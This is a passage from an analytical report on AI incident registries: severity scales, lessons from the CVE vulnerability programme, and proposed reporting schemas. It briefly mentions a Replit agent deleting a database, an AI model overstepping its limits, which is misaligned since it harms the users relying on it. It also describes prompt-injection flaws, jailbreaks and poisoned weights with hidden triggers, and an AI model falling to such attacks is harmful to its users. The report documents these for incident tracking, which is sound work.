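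Ren Bin Lee Dixon and Heather Frase, in a January 2025 brief for CSET, examined AIM along with AIID, AIAAIC, AVID and other sources. They concluded that these efforts often lacked a systematic way to judge severity. Dixon and Frase propose that incident reports include seven factors:

| Factor | What a reporter would record |
|---|---|
| Remediability | Whether those affected can return to an equivalent situation |
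| Level of severity | How acutely the harm affected them |
| Distribution | Whether it fell disproportionately on a person, group or population |
| Exposed population size | An estimate of everyone adversely affected |
| Duration | How long they experienced the harm |
| Optionality | Whether they could challenge, correct or opt out of the system's output |
| Frequency | How often they experienced the harm |

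Dixon and Frase define "exposed population size" as the number of people harmed. Researchers could easily confuse this number with the exposure figures they need to calculate a rate.

Dixon and Frase deliberately do not provide a rating scale. They note that people, organisations and governments may judge the same harm differently, depending on the social and legal context. Laws also set their own thresholds for serious harm. Sidhu and colleagues find no standard classification that would let companies compare how they prioritise incidents.

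### Why ordered labels can't simply be averaged

Labels such as "minor", "moderate" and "severe" have an order but no fixed distances between them. Numbering them 1, 2 and 3 makes the step from minor to moderate look as large as the step from moderate to severe.

Suppose system A caused two moderate incidents, while system B caused one minor and one severe incident. The table shows each system's average severity under three ways of assigning numbers to the labels, all of which keep the labels in the correct order.

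| Values for minor, moderate and severe | Average for A | Average for B |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 1, 2, 10 | 2 | 5.5 |
| 1, 5, 6 | 5 | 3.5 |

Systems A and B tie under one choice, B is worse under another, and A is worse under the third. To pick one of these choices, someone has to decide how many moderate incidents are as bad as a severe one. Converting the labels to a score from 0 to 10 requires the same decision. A score that covers several types of harm also requires a way to compare, say, a broken leg with a lost job.

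Researchers can still compare systems using ordered labels without making these decisions, by reporting the share of incidents at or above each level. If one system's share is at least as large as another's at every level, its average severity will be at least as high, however anyone spaces the labels. In the example, A has a larger share at moderate or above and B has a larger share at severe, so the labels alone don't show which is worse.

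CVSS scores are decimals, but they depend on choices its maintainers made when they assigned a target range to each severity level and fitted an equation to those ranges. A flaw that scores 8 is rated as more severe than one that scores 4, but not necessarily twice as severe.

### Two attempts to analyse ordered ratings

In *AI Harmonics*, Vei, Giudici and colleagues (2025) developed an index called AIH that ranks types of harm using only ordered severity. They tested it on 816 expert annotations of AIAAIC incidents from March and April 2024. The annotations recorded who was harmed and how, but not how severe the harm was.

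The researchers therefore ranked nine groups of people and organisations as a stand-in for severity. Artists and content creators ranked lowest, users sixth, and the general public highest. They described this order as illustrative, and others could choose a different one. A harm counts as more severe if it falls on a higher-ranked group, so an artist's ruined career would count for less than a minor inconvenience to the general public.

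Vei and colleagues define AIH as the area under a curve, with the cumulative share of harms on one axis and the rank on the other. This works out as:

AIH = (average rank − 0.5) ÷ number of ranks

If every harm of a given type fell on users, who rank sixth of nine, that type's AIH would be 5.5 ÷ 9, or 0.61. The highest AIH was 0.85, for political and economic harm. Physical and psychological harm were both at 0.73, and financial and business harm had the lowest, 0.51.

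The index discards any numbers attached to the severity labels, replaces them with equally spaced ranks and averages the ranks. This treats the levels as equally far apart, just as numbering minor, moderate and severe harm 1, 2 and 3 would, although Vei and colleagues say that the index avoids assumptions about the distances between levels.

They also compared AIH with an older measure, the Criticality Index, and found that the two agreed closely. But they show that one is a linear transformation of the other, so the agreement isn't independent evidence.

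The ranking of harms changed little when the researchers swapped neighbouring groups in the order. After up to five random swaps, its correlation with the original ranking was at least 0.98. Larger changes to the order matter much more. The AIH for political and economic harm could be anywhere from 0.13 to 0.86 depending on the order, so people with very different views about whose harm matters most could reach opposite conclusions.

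Giudici and colleagues applied AIH to the MIT tracker, whose ratings describe the harm itself. Malicious content had the highest value for direct harm, at 0.36. Financial harm (0.31) ranked above physical harm (0.27), the reverse of their order in the AIAAIC data. The AIAAIC analysis ranked the victims, while the MIT analysis ranked the harm and included every incident, even those with little or no harm of the type in question. The reversal therefore doesn't imply a disagreement between the registries about which harms are worse.

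The researchers then combined the direct, indirect and inferred ratings using a Lorenz zonoid. A Lorenz curve shows how unequally something such as income is divided, and a zonoid extends the idea to several quantities. For each type of harm, they counted how many incidents had each rating from 1 to 5 on each pathway, then measured how unevenly the incidents were spread across the ratings.

Giudici and colleagues found the highest concentration on their main index in environmental harm, at 0.461, followed by infrastructure, property, physical and democracy-related harm. Malicious content had the lowest, at 0.359. They suggest that the most concentrated categories may deserve closer examination, but warn that a high value doesn't by itself mean greater severity.

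That warning matters because the index measures how concentrated the ratings are, whatever their level. It would be about 0.462 if all 1,498 incidents were rated 1 on every pathway, and the same if they were all rated 5. The value for environmental harm was almost exactly that. AIH does take the order of the ratings into account, and its value for direct environmental harm was 0.2499, compared with 0.25 if every incident were rated 1. So environmental harm came first because almost every incident had the same low rating for it.

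The zonoid method avoids assigning distances between the ratings, but its final index also discards their order. The index can show whether ratings cluster, and a table of how many incidents received each rating would show where they cluster.

### Two incidents and a minimal record

Even within one registry, the scale used can determine which of two incidents ranks as more severe. Giudici and colleagues reproduce some of the tracker's ratings for AIID's Incident 1, about unsuitable videos on YouTube Kids, and Incident 3, about the Boeing 737 MAX crashes.

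| Incident | Physical harm, direct | Malicious content, direct | Privacy, inferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube Kids videos | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Boeing 737 MAX crashes | 4 | 1 | 1 |

The crashes rate worse on the physical scale and the videos on the malicious content scale. Adding the three ratings puts the crashes ahead by 6 to 5, but doubling the weight of malicious content puts the videos ahead by 8 to 7. The ratings allow this second ranking, although few people would accept it.

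Registries could make severity easier to compare by recording a few facts about the harm before anyone turns them into a score. At a minimum, they would need four fields:

- **Number affected:** a count or range, with a note of whether it refers to people, organisations or accounts.
- **Type of harm:** a separate entry for each type, so that one death and a thousand privacy breaches don't become 1,001 identical harms.
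- **Reversibility:** whether those affected can recover fully, partly or not at all.
- **Confidence:** how well the evidence supports each of the other fields.

For the crashes, an editor could enter the number of deaths from official records, mark the harm as irreversible and give both entries high confidence. For the videos, the number of children affected and the lasting effects might both be unknown. An editor should record them as unknown, because a 0 would mean nobody was harmed and a middle rating would be a guess.

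Registries need separate fields for possible damage and urgency. A CVSS score should be listed with its version, its vector and the name of whoever assigned it. A judgement about urgency needs a date, since a fix or a new attack can quickly change it.

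## What software vulnerability enumeration teaches

Software security has had shared identifiers for flaws since 1999. The organisation that assigns a flaw's identifier doesn't have to be the one that classifies the flaw or scores its severity. AI registries could copy much of this arrangement, but some of it depends on features of software flaws that AI incidents lack.

### The naming problem of 1999

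In the late 1990s, each security tool had its own database of known flaws and its own names for them. Route Fifty's *Mitre publishes a dictionary of security threats* (2000) describes a flaw that let attackers run commands on a server remotely. The flaw reportedly had 10 names and descriptions in different vendors' databases. An administrator whose tools reported two names could not easily tell whether they referred to one flaw or two.

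In *Towards a Common Enumeration of Vulnerabilities*, Mann and Christey (1999) described the same difficulty at MITRE, where they were using several vulnerability databases together. They discussed the obstacles to interoperability and proposed a common list of vulnerabilities to make sharing data easier.

The first version of CVE had 321 records, according to the CVE Program's *25th Anniversary Report* (2024). An editorial board voted on each candidate. Each record had a number, a brief description and a reference to further information.

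CVE left further details to other databases, and some users noticed the gaps at once. Aylward (1999), in *The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures taxonomy*, quotes a mailing-list post by Ted Doty, who called CVE a good start but did not expect it to replace his own organisation's database soon. CVE had no information about operating systems, and users could not sort it to find, say, the high-risk flaws that might affect Solaris. But its short records also made it easy to adopt, because vendors could keep their own databases and add a CVE number to each entry.

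### From discovery to published record

More than 530 organisations can now assign CVE numbers. These CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) include software makers, open-source projects, researchers and national security teams. Each has a defined scope, such as its own products. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) set out the process:

1. Whoever finds a flaw contacts the CNA with the most appropriate scope, which is often the product's maker.
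2. The CNA decides whether the flaw is a vulnerability. Someone must be able to exploit it to harm the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a system, or to violate a security policy.
3. If it is, the CNA assigns a number. If the flaw is already public and the CNA refuses or doesn't reply within 72 hours, a supervising organisation called a Root decides instead. When the Root finds a vulnerability, it has another 72 hours to have a different CNA assign the number.
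4. The CNA publishes the record within 72 hours of making the number public. The record needs at least one product that is or may be affected, the type or cause of the flaw, a description in English and a public reference.
5. Anyone may dispute the record. The CNA can correct it, merge it with another, split it or reject it, and has to explain a rejection.

A software maker therefore decides first whether a flaw in its product gets a number, but its decision isn't final. Microsoft, for instance, reportedly chose not to assign a number to the Copilot audit-log flaw. Under the current rules, a Root must review such a refusal if the flaw is public.

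The rules also define the counting unit, which is a flaw that someone could fix independently of others:

| Situation | CVE numbers |
|---|---|
| One error occurs only when another does | One |
| Several products contain the same vulnerable code | One |
| Several products have similar flaws in separate code | One for each |
| The CNA can't tell whether two flaws are independently fixable | One |
| The CNA can't tell whether the products share code | One for each |

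These rules settle in advance the kind of question AIID's editors face when deciding how to divide up a series of car crashes. They still leave room for judgement, and a CNA that can't decide whether something is a vulnerability should assign a number anyway so that people can discuss the problem.

### Identifier, weakness, score and enrichment

A CVE number identifies a flaw without describing it. The description comes from other systems:

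| Part | What it records | Who usually supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| CVE number | Which flaw it is | The CNA |
| CWE number | The type of weakness | The CNA, or an organisation that adds to the record later |
| CVSS score | How severe the flaw is | The CNA, NVD or CISA |
| Enrichment | Standard product names, evidence of exploitation and other details | NVD or CISA |

CVE-2024-3303 identifies a flaw in GitLab, a platform for software developers, that could allow an attacker to use prompt injection to extract the contents of a private issue. The record, which CIRCL reproduces, also gives a CWE type specifically for prompts to language models, and CISA added that it knew of no exploitation. Someone could revise the weakness type or the evidence of exploitation without changing the number that everyone else uses.

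Since 2024 the record format has had separate sections for the CNA and for organisations that enrich the record. These organisations cannot overwrite what the CNA wrote, so readers can see who supplied each piece of information and where contributors disagree.

### Growth through federation

For its first 17 years, CVE relied on MITRE to assign nearly all of its numbers, which caused backlogs as demand grew. In October 2016 the program began requiring CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) to publish their own records, so that the people who knew a product best would describe its flaws. CNAs of last resort handle flaws that no other CNA covers.

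| Year | Records published | CNAs | Share of records from CNAs of last resort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 6,457 | 24 | 100% |
| 2017 | 14,644 | 78 | 50% |
| 2020 | 18,364 | 144 | 42% |
| 2023 | 28,961 | 354 | 21% |
| 2024, to September | 28,392 | 408 | 16% |

The number of records more than doubled in the first year. Automation also helped. Lisa Olson, a manager at Microsoft, recalled that reserving a number once took days or weeks, even for a CNA, but took seconds by 2024.

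The number of recorded vulnerabilities jumped in 2017 because the program could name flaws that it would previously have missed or named late, not because software had become twice as dangerous. An AI registry that recruited many new contributors would see a similar jump.

### The NVD backlog

Different organisations came to assign CVE numbers, but enriching the records remained largely centralised. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs NVD, which aimed to analyse every CVE record. A large backlog built up from early 2024, and NIST never cleared it.

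NIST (2026) says that submissions rose by 263 per cent between 2020 and 2025, but this may be an error. The CVE Program published 18,364 records in 2020, and Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026) gives 48,171 for 2025. The later figure is about 262 per cent of the earlier one, an increase of 162 per cent. NVD still fell behind in 2025, although it enriched nearly 42,000 records, 45 per cent more than in any earlier year.

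On 15 April 2026 NIST stopped trying to enrich everything. According to ITPro, it now gives priority to three groups of flaws:

- those that CISA lists as known to be exploited
- those in software that the federal government uses
- those in software that a US executive order defines as critical

Other records still appear in NVD but have no scheduled date for enrichment. NIST gave the whole backlog from before March 2026 the same status. Users can ask NIST to enrich a particular record.

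The gaps in NVD's data aren't random, which makes the data harder to use for statistics. A flaw in an obscure AI library would probably wait for analysis unless attackers exploited it or a federal agency used the library. A chart of AI flaws by severity or product could therefore omit many less prominent tools.

NIST also no longer routinely gives its own severity score to a flaw that the CNA has already scored. If researchers had found the Copilot email flaw a year later, NVD's 7.5 might never have appeared beside Microsoft's 9.3, and readers would have seen only the vendor's score, with no sign that another analyst might disagree.

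### Funding and rival identifiers

CVE also depends on a single sponsor, CISA. In April 2025 CISA's contract with MITRE to run the program nearly expired. Cybersecurity Dive (2026) reports that experts then began to question whether the US government should be in charge of such an important program. Lindsey Cerkovnik, who leads CISA's work on vulnerability response, said in April 2026 that funding was secure and had "never been an issue".

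Other identifier systems have appeared alongside CVE, but so far they have mostly kept its numbers. The European Union's vulnerability database is built around CVE identifiers. GCVE, a parallel initiative, lists the GitLab flaw as GCVE-0-2024-3303, which adds a prefix to CVE's year and number, so a program can match the two records without comparing their text.

The systems could diverge if they began to number the same new flaws separately. Olson, who sits on CVE's board, warned in August 2026 that the program had to "rise to the moment" or a competitor could replace it. AI incident registries, by contrast, already use their own numbers and have no common numbering system to extend.

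### The surge in AI-found flaws

AI models can now find large numbers of software flaws. In early 2026, FIRST forecast about 50,000 new CVEs for the year, and the security engineer Jerry Gamblin forecast 70,135. By mid-April Gamblin had counted 18,247, which was 27.9 per cent more than in the same period of 2025, according to Infosecurity Magazine.

The CVE Program held an online forum about the surge in reports on 30 July 2026, and more than 700 people from 70 countries registered. In the CVE Program's notes (2026), some participants describe a tenfold rise in reports, along with more duplicates and false positives. Because participants chose to attend, they may have been under more pressure than most, but other figures support their accounts. GitHub, which hosts software projects, had already issued more than 7,000 CVE numbers by early August.

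The forum's speakers disagreed about how alarming this was. Gamblin argued that CVE exists to name flaws, so a longer list doesn't show that software has become less safe. Others pointed out that every plausible report takes time to check. Daniel Larson of CISA said that AI tools were finding flaws in abandoned projects, where it may be unclear who should assign a CVE number. The forum reached no clear consensus on broader changes to the program.

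Two talks are also relevant to how AI registries might use language models. Erick Galinkin of NVIDIA said that AI-assisted reports can exaggerate severity, and that models may do better when they assess each CVSS input against defined criteria instead of producing a score directly. Obinna Okeke of Bowling Green State University found that models were better at recognising vulnerable code than at choosing the right CWE type. The models often chose the correct CWE family but the wrong type within it.

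The CVE Program has given OpenAI and Anthropic temporary status as CNAs, so that they can assign numbers to flaws their models discover in certain software. Its *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* requires the companies to provide reproducible evidence, have people validate the findings and check for duplicates. They can't assign a number if the product's maker is itself a CNA. If it isn't, they must contact the maker and wait 72 hours, in case it prefers to use another CNA.

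The pilot will run for six months before a formal review. It concerns flaws that AI finds and doesn't settle whether a flaw in an AI model can have a CVE number.

### The dispute over AI models

NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues that models should almost never have CVEs. A model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, do nothing until other software loads and runs them. NVIDIA sorts most proposed model CVEs into three groups:

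- flaws in the surrounding software, which should get a CVE under that software's name
- tampering with weights or data on the way to the user, which supply-chain checks handle better
- statistical behaviour, such as memorising training data or giving wrong answers to manipulated inputs

NVIDIA compares the third group to a database that answers a malicious query. The database works as designed, and the application that passed on the query is at fault. Almost any model is vulnerable to such attacks if people have unrestricted access to it. Giving each model a number would therefore restate a general fact about machine learning without telling anyone what to fix.

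NVIDIA allows one exception, when an attacker poisons the training data to plant a hidden trigger, because the resulting weights are a specific file that users can identify and avoid.

Security companies have argued for wider coverage of AI vulnerabilities. Keller, in *No CVE, no problem?*, points out that CVE numbers let defenders connect warnings, scanning tools and fixes from different vendors. AI vulnerabilities have no equivalent standard, which he blames for inconsistent reporting and uneven fixes. In *Bridging Cybersecurity and AI*, Palo Alto Networks calls for new AI vulnerability standards to become part of CVE.

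CVE's rules partly support each side. CNAs may not accept or reject a flaw solely because the technology is AI. They are also supposed to assign numbers whether or not a fix exists, which weakens NVIDIA's argument that CVEs are for "discrete, fixable weaknesses". But being able to get around an "inherently imperfect" protection generally doesn't count as a vulnerability. This seems to exclude many jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training.

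Much of the dispute depends on whether developers can use a model securely. CVE has a rule for products that are vulnerable because they rely on another product. If there is a secure way to use the other product, each application that uses it insecurely gets its own CVE number. If there is no secure way, the underlying problem gets a single number.

Suppose a language model follows instructions hidden in an email. If developers can prevent harm by limiting what the model may read and send, the rule points to a separate CVE for each application that lacks those limits, as NVIDIA recommends. If no design can prevent the harm, the rule points to one CVE for the shared weakness. A CNA that is unsure should assign separate CVEs, so the default favours NVIDIA's position until someone shows that secure use is impossible.

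The CVE Program has been slow to give more specific guidance. In August 2024 the CVE Board (2024) discussed whether poor output could be a vulnerability, and whether a model trained for medicine was vulnerable if a company used it for business. It also asked how to record versions of a service that changes daily. The current rules partly resolve the last question by allowing a record to identify a product by date and requiring a special tag on the record if the product exists only as a hosted service.

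By October 2025, a working group had drafted a playbook on when AI flaws should get CVE numbers. According to minutes from the CVE Board (2025), the group emphasised that most problems arise in applications of AI models, not in the models themselves. The GitLab and Copilot flaws fit this pattern, because their records name the product rather than the model behind it.

NVIDIA's approach works well when an application's developer can fix the problem, but it doesn't cover a flaw that makes one version of a model behave badly in every application. AVID could give such a flaw an identifier, but it has so few entries that hardly anyone could rely on it.

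### How many CVEs concern AI

Maugeri (2025), in *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, used a system of several AI agents to classify about 128,000 CVEs from 2021 to 2025. Some agents proposed labels and others criticised them. The system identified 1.57 per cent of the records as relevant to AI:

| Category | Share of all CVEs | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary flaws in the software used to build and run AI | 1.05% | 1,340 |
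| Attacks on AI itself, such as manipulated inputs | 0.52% | 670 |

Two thirds of the AI-related records thus describe conventional flaws. This fits NVIDIA's view, but it can't show that models have few flaws of their own, because any reports about models that CNAs turn away never enter the list Maugeri analysed. He also found that some categories in NIST's taxonomy of attacks on AI were underrepresented, and called for more detailed reports.

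Counts of AI-related CVEs depend heavily on the definition. Using a narrow one, Fluency Security (2025) counted only four in 2024 and thirteen in part of 2025, while Expel was tracking more than 1,250 across 50 types of product. A common identifier lets analysts check which flaws others included, but it doesn't make them agree on what counts as AI.

### What AI vendors accept

A product's maker usually has the first chance to assign a CVE number, so its policy on incoming reports matters. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors. The researchers took the vendors from lists of AI products by the market research firm Gartner, and searched company websites and bug bounty platforms for each policy.

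They found no public reporting channel at 36 per cent of the vendors. Only 18 per cent mentioned AI vulnerabilities. Among the policies that did, vendors were much more willing to accept some problems than others:

| Type of problem | Policies that accept it | Policies that exclude it | Share that accept it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 0 | 100% |
| Model extraction (copying a model or its behaviour) | 9 | 1 | 90% |
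| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 | 71% |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 | 45% |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 | 27% |
| Hallucination (confidently stating something false) | 1 | 6 | 14% |

The numbers are small, so a few policy changes could shift these shares considerably, but the order is still informative. Vendors readily accept problems that resemble conventional security breaches or threaten their own intellectual property, and mostly reject those that concern the content of a model's output.

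Some of the vendors' reasons are similar to NVIDIA's. Seven vendors excluded behaviour that they considered normal for a model, and eight wanted a demonstrable effect on security. Google noted that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and may be impossible to prevent completely. Five vendors excluded problems that researchers could not reproduce reliably.

Piao and colleagues sorted the vendors into three groups. They classed 46 as proactive, because these vendors explained how to report AI flaws, and 115 as silent on the subject. The other 103 either rejected AI reports or had no reporting channel. At least 20 companies updated their policies in 2024, so these counts may have changed. A written policy also doesn't show how a company treats the reports it receives.

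The researchers then compared the policies with 320 AIID incidents linked to these vendors. Most of the incidents concerned the safety of a model's content, whereas the policies focused on technical vulnerabilities. So even if every AI vendor became a CNA, many of the incidents in AIID would still have no CVE number.

### What carries over to incidents

CVE's most useful lesson for incident registries is that a common record can be very small. CVE solved the naming problem with just a number, a sentence and a link. Registries could share a similar record without first agreeing on a definition of harm, a taxonomy or a severity scale.

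An incident's classification should stay separate from its identifier, as it does in CVE and the Agent Incident Registry. For example, the Replit agent's deletion of a database could have one permanent identifier, with AIID's description in one section of the record and the OECD's labels in another. Replit could then add its own account without changing either.

Federated assignment would also help, because no small team can find incidents in every country and language. CVE shows that it needs clear scopes, a deadline and someone to handle cases that nobody else covers. It also needs a way to withdraw duplicates so that their numbers still lead to a record. When two CVE records turn out to describe the same flaw, the CNA keeps one and marks the other as rejected, with an explanation.

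CVE gives a software maker the first chance to number a vulnerability in its product, which makes sense because the maker knows the product best and has to write the fix. Incident registries should not copy this, because the company behind a harmful incident may be facing a lawsuit and has good reason to deny that the incident took place. Registries and regulators would be better numbering authorities, with companies free to comment on the incident records.

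NVD's backlog shows the risk of relying on one office to add all the details to vulnerability records. AIID already has a similar problem, since its human annotators have labelled only a minority of incidents. If several organisations can add labels, the loss of one is less serious. Having several funders helps in the same way, because a shared ID number is valuable only if people expect it to last.

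### What does not carry over

CVE counts two flaws separately if they can be fixed independently. That rule doesn't work for incidents, because nobody can fix an event that has already happened. If the same faulty code caused a dozen fatal crashes, CVE would count one vulnerability, while a road safety agency would want to know about each crash. Incident registries need a rule based on the occurrence, such as Allmendinger and colleagues' "harmful event or continuous episode". A separate field could then link all twelve crashes to the flaw.

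A CVE record also has to give the vulnerability's type or cause, which a CNA may leave out only while it lacks the information. For many AI incidents, the cause will never be public, because the evidence is in a company's private logs or the parties settle out of court. An incident record therefore has to allow "unknown" as a permanent answer.

Researchers can often confirm a software flaw by repeating the attack, but they can't repeat the events that led to a suicide after months of conversation with a chatbot. Even with the full transcript, people may disagree about how much the chatbot contributed. CVE tags contested records as "disputed", and in October 2025 its board discussed whether a panel should settle long-running disputes or the record should present both sides. For AI incidents, presenting both sides is the better choice because a registry has no test to settle such disputes.

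The lack of a patch also weakens the incentive to use a shared number. Administrators look up a CVE number to find out whether they need an update, and vendors include it in their advisories to help them check. An AI incident number would mainly help researchers, journalists and regulators. Companies would gain little by quoting it, so its adoption would depend on the registries or on a legal requirement.

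## Proposals for shared schemas and reporting forms

Since 2024, researchers, standards bodies and the OECD have proposed several common formats for AI incident records. Some would standardise what registries store, and others the forms people use to submit reports. The proposals were a response to real differences between registries, although published counts of those differences need careful reading.

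### How much the fields differ

Agarwal and Nene compared AIID's fields with AIAAIC's in May 2024, when the registries held 657 and 905 incidents respectively. Only six fields appeared in both: record number, title, description, date, deployer and developer. Another 12 appeared only in AIAAIC, including country, sector, technology and harm, and one appeared only in AIID, for the people harmed or nearly harmed.

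AIID had only seven fields in this comparison, so an overlap of six covers nearly all of them. The comparison left out AIID's optional taxonomies, such as CSET's, which records the sector, location and type of harm for some incidents.

The count of common fields also depends on judgement. *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) found five instead of six, because this time AIAAIC was treated as having no summary. Another researcher might reasonably have counted AIAAIC's "Description/links" column as one.

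*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) examined 12 reporting systems from AI companies, security agencies and registries. It covers the forms that people fill in rather than the records that registries publish. The table shows seven of the systems.

| Reporting system | Required fields | Total fields | What it accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's security form | 4 | 7 | Vulnerabilities in OpenAI's systems |
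| AIAAIC | 9 | 10 | Hazards, vulnerabilities and incidents |
| AVID | 6 | 13–19 | Vulnerabilities and hazards |
| AIID | 7 | 19 | Hazards, vulnerabilities and incidents |
| OECD framework | 7 | 29 | Hazards, vulnerabilities and incidents |
| CISA | 18–20 | 28–45 | Security incidents |
| MITRE ATLAS | 15 | 53 | Incidents of all kinds |

A longer form doesn't always collect a wider range of information. Longpre and colleagues checked each form for a standard list of topics and found 21 of them in the OECD's form, which has 29 fields, but only 19 in MITRE's, which has 53. A registry's records can also have more fields than its form. AIAAIC's form has 10 fields, while Agarwal and Nene counted 18 in the repository, so its curators presumably add the rest. Two registries could therefore adopt the same form and still publish different records.

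The differences slow reporters down. Someone who finds a flaw that affects OpenAI's, Google's and Anthropic's models has to complete a separate form for each company. Only three of the 12 systems allow anonymous reports. Only two have a field for whether the flaw is already public: Google's and that of the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), which helps companies respond to vulnerabilities jointly. Companies told the researchers that they also need a model's version and access route, but most forms collect only its name or leave the details to free text.

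### A common record for governments

The OECD's framework has become the basis for most formal standards work. Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025) set out the framework in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*. They began with 88 possible criteria from four sources: AIID, AIM, the OECD's portal for product recalls and its scheme for classifying AI systems. They kept the 10 that appeared in at least three sources and added 19 to cover other important details.

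Seven of the resulting 29 criteria are mandatory:

- title
- description
- how the AI system relates to the incident
- information about the submitter
- supporting material
- severity, from "hazard" to "disaster"
- type of harm

The optional criteria include the date, country, number of people affected, and the system's task and level of autonomy. Reporters can also name the system, its version, and the organisations that developed or deployed it.

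This short mandatory list makes reporting easier but record linkage harder. A valid report can omit the date, product and company, which are among the most useful clues that two records describe the same event. If half the records in each of two registries named the product, and the omissions were unrelated, only a quarter of matching pairs would have the name in both records. An identifier would make these clues less important, but the framework has no field for one.

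Perset and colleagues intended the framework for governments, national authorities and anyone else who reports incidents. It defines the data, but each country can design its own form, make more fields mandatory and decide how to respond. The OECD planned to accept public submissions to AIM in this format and to label news stories with the same criteria. At the time, AIM's severity labels, which included "injury" and "death", were mostly about physical harm, so the OECD had two severity scales of its own to reconcile.

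ETSI, a European standards organisation, has turned the OECD criteria into a machine-readable format. Its *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); AI Incident Reporting; Part 2* (2026) defines a record with 30 fields, one for each of the 29 criteria and one for the format's version. The record uses JSON, a common text format for exchanging data. *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); AI Incident Reporting; Part 1* (2026) sets out the wider framework, which allows for other kinds of record, including one for security incidents.

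ETSI's published format contains mistakes that would prevent exchange. Its list of severity levels has "incident" twice and omits "disaster", the OECD's most severe level. Several commas are missing, so a program can't load the schema as printed. The text lets reporters choose several types of harm, but the schema defines the field as a single value. ETSI could easily correct these mistakes, but until it does, two developers who repair the schema independently may produce incompatible versions.

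The OECD also asked a joint committee of the international standards bodies ISO and IEC to turn the framework into a global standard. The case for this work, hosted by BSI, the British standards body, is that countries will otherwise develop separate frameworks that are much harder to align later. Garris's *Role of ISO/IEC 25870* describes a working draft with 36 data elements and a target date of October 2027, and lists compatibility with the OECD framework as a guiding principle.

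The draft nonetheless defines incidents to include near misses and other events that "can result in harm", whereas the OECD would classify an event without actual harm as a hazard. A program could copy every field correctly from one format to the other and still produce a different count of incidents. The draft also leaves open who must report an incident, to whom and under what conditions.

### Reports for regulators and particular industries

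Dixon and Frase, whose CSET work includes the seven factors for describing harm, designed their proposal for mandatory reporting. Sidhu and colleagues say its components cover the type of incident, the nature and severity of harm, technical data, the people and organisations affected, and the context. Reports would cover near misses as well as incidents.

CSET's technical requirements are more demanding than the OECD's. They include model cards and system cards (documents in which developers describe a model or a product built on it) and datasheets about training data. A company can supply these documents, but a member of the public who was harmed usually can't, so the proposal would work poorly as a public submission form. It suits a regulator that can compel companies to answer.

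Agarwal and Nene designed their schema for critical digital infrastructure such as telecommunications and energy networks. It has 30 fields, four of which hold submission details that the registry would keep private. By their count, six of the others were in neither AIID nor AIAAIC: application version, severity, cause, and harm to property, mental health and human rights. They define the fields in words but do not specify a file format, so two operators could follow the schema and still produce incompatible files.

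Their accompanying taxonomy is much more specific than a general registry's. Its categories include failures of core networks and of connected devices such as smart meters, and its four severity levels range from brief slowdowns to nationwide outages. A grid operator could apply these levels quickly, but they don't suit every harm in the industry. Agarwal and Nene (2025) warn in *Incorporating AI incident reporting into telecommunications law and policy* that AI in core telecommunications systems can amplify existing inequities, partly because some areas have historically had better infrastructure and so supply different training data. An AI system that persistently gave poorer areas worse service might never cause an outage, so the levels' examples would be little help in rating it.

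Sidhu and colleagues' template deals best with information that emerges gradually. The organisation that receives an initial report assigns it a number, which the reporter reuses in follow-up and final reports. Reporters mark dates, economic damage and the number of people affected as known, estimated or unknown. They describe what the system did separately from what they think caused it, so they can later revise their explanation without altering the original observation.

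The template is stricter about the AI system itself. It requires the model's name and version, with no "unknown" box for either, but someone harmed by a customer-service chatbot may know only whose website it was on. The template also has no field for the company that developed or deployed the system, so that information would appear only if the reporter worked there or mentioned it in a description.

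### One report for several recipients

FLARE-AI is an open-source form that lets someone write one report and send it to several organisations. It covers flaws of every kind, whether or not they have caused harm.

The form has eight steps. In step 1, the reporter states whether harm has already occurred, whether someone could use the flaw maliciously, and whether the report involves child sexual abuse material. If it does, the site directs the reporter to specialist authorities and blocks the submission, because even possessing such evidence can be illegal. The other two answers classify the report as a hazard, a vulnerability, a security incident or another real-world incident.

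In step 2, the reporter selects the affected systems and can give contact details. Later parts of the form cover the harm, the evidence and any plans to publish the flaw. Questions about attackers appear only if malicious use is possible. Six fields are required, and the longest version of the form has 30.

In step 8, the reporter can download the report or send it. FLARE-AI uses the earlier answers to suggest recipients, such as the model's developer, a security agency or an incident registry, and the reporter chooses among them. FLARE-AI sends the report through a direct software connection or by email, and doesn't keep a central copy.

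The report is available in JSON-LD, a version of JSON in which fields can link to shared definitions and web pages. For example, a report can link a model's name to the developer's page about it, so that software can identify the product without relying on the name alone.

These links help only if the reporter enters the right information. Longpre and colleagues publish an example report about researchers who extracted part of the weights of OpenAI models. The description names two models, ada and babbage, but the field for the affected system lists only GPT-3.5-Turbo. A program that sorted reports by that field would miss both models. The example also marks harm as having occurred, although the Agent Incident Registry would probably class a similar experiment as a demonstration.

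The team consulted 49 experts at 32 organisations between June and August 2025 while developing the form. The experts included 14 academic researchers, nine people from AI developers and six from incident databases. Security researchers tested early versions by reporting real flaws they had found. These researchers wanted a short form, while the organisations that receive reports wanted more detail, so the final form has few required fields and many optional ones.

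The consultation also led the team to add an "unknown" option for the model and make contact details optional. They separated severity for individuals from severity for society, because a chatbot that flatters users may do little harm to one person but a lot across a population. Most of the organisations consulted were in North America and Europe, so the form may suit reporters elsewhere less well.

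AIID's plans would connect the registries themselves. In a federation, each registry would keep its own records and rules but share identifiers or data with the others. The common identifier that McGregor and colleagues were planning in 2022 would be one way to do this. Perset and colleagues also describe the OECD and AIID as collaborating on monitoring and reporting. Some records are already transferred between registries by hand. By May 2024, AIAAIC had submitted 25 of AIID's incidents, about 4 per cent of the total.

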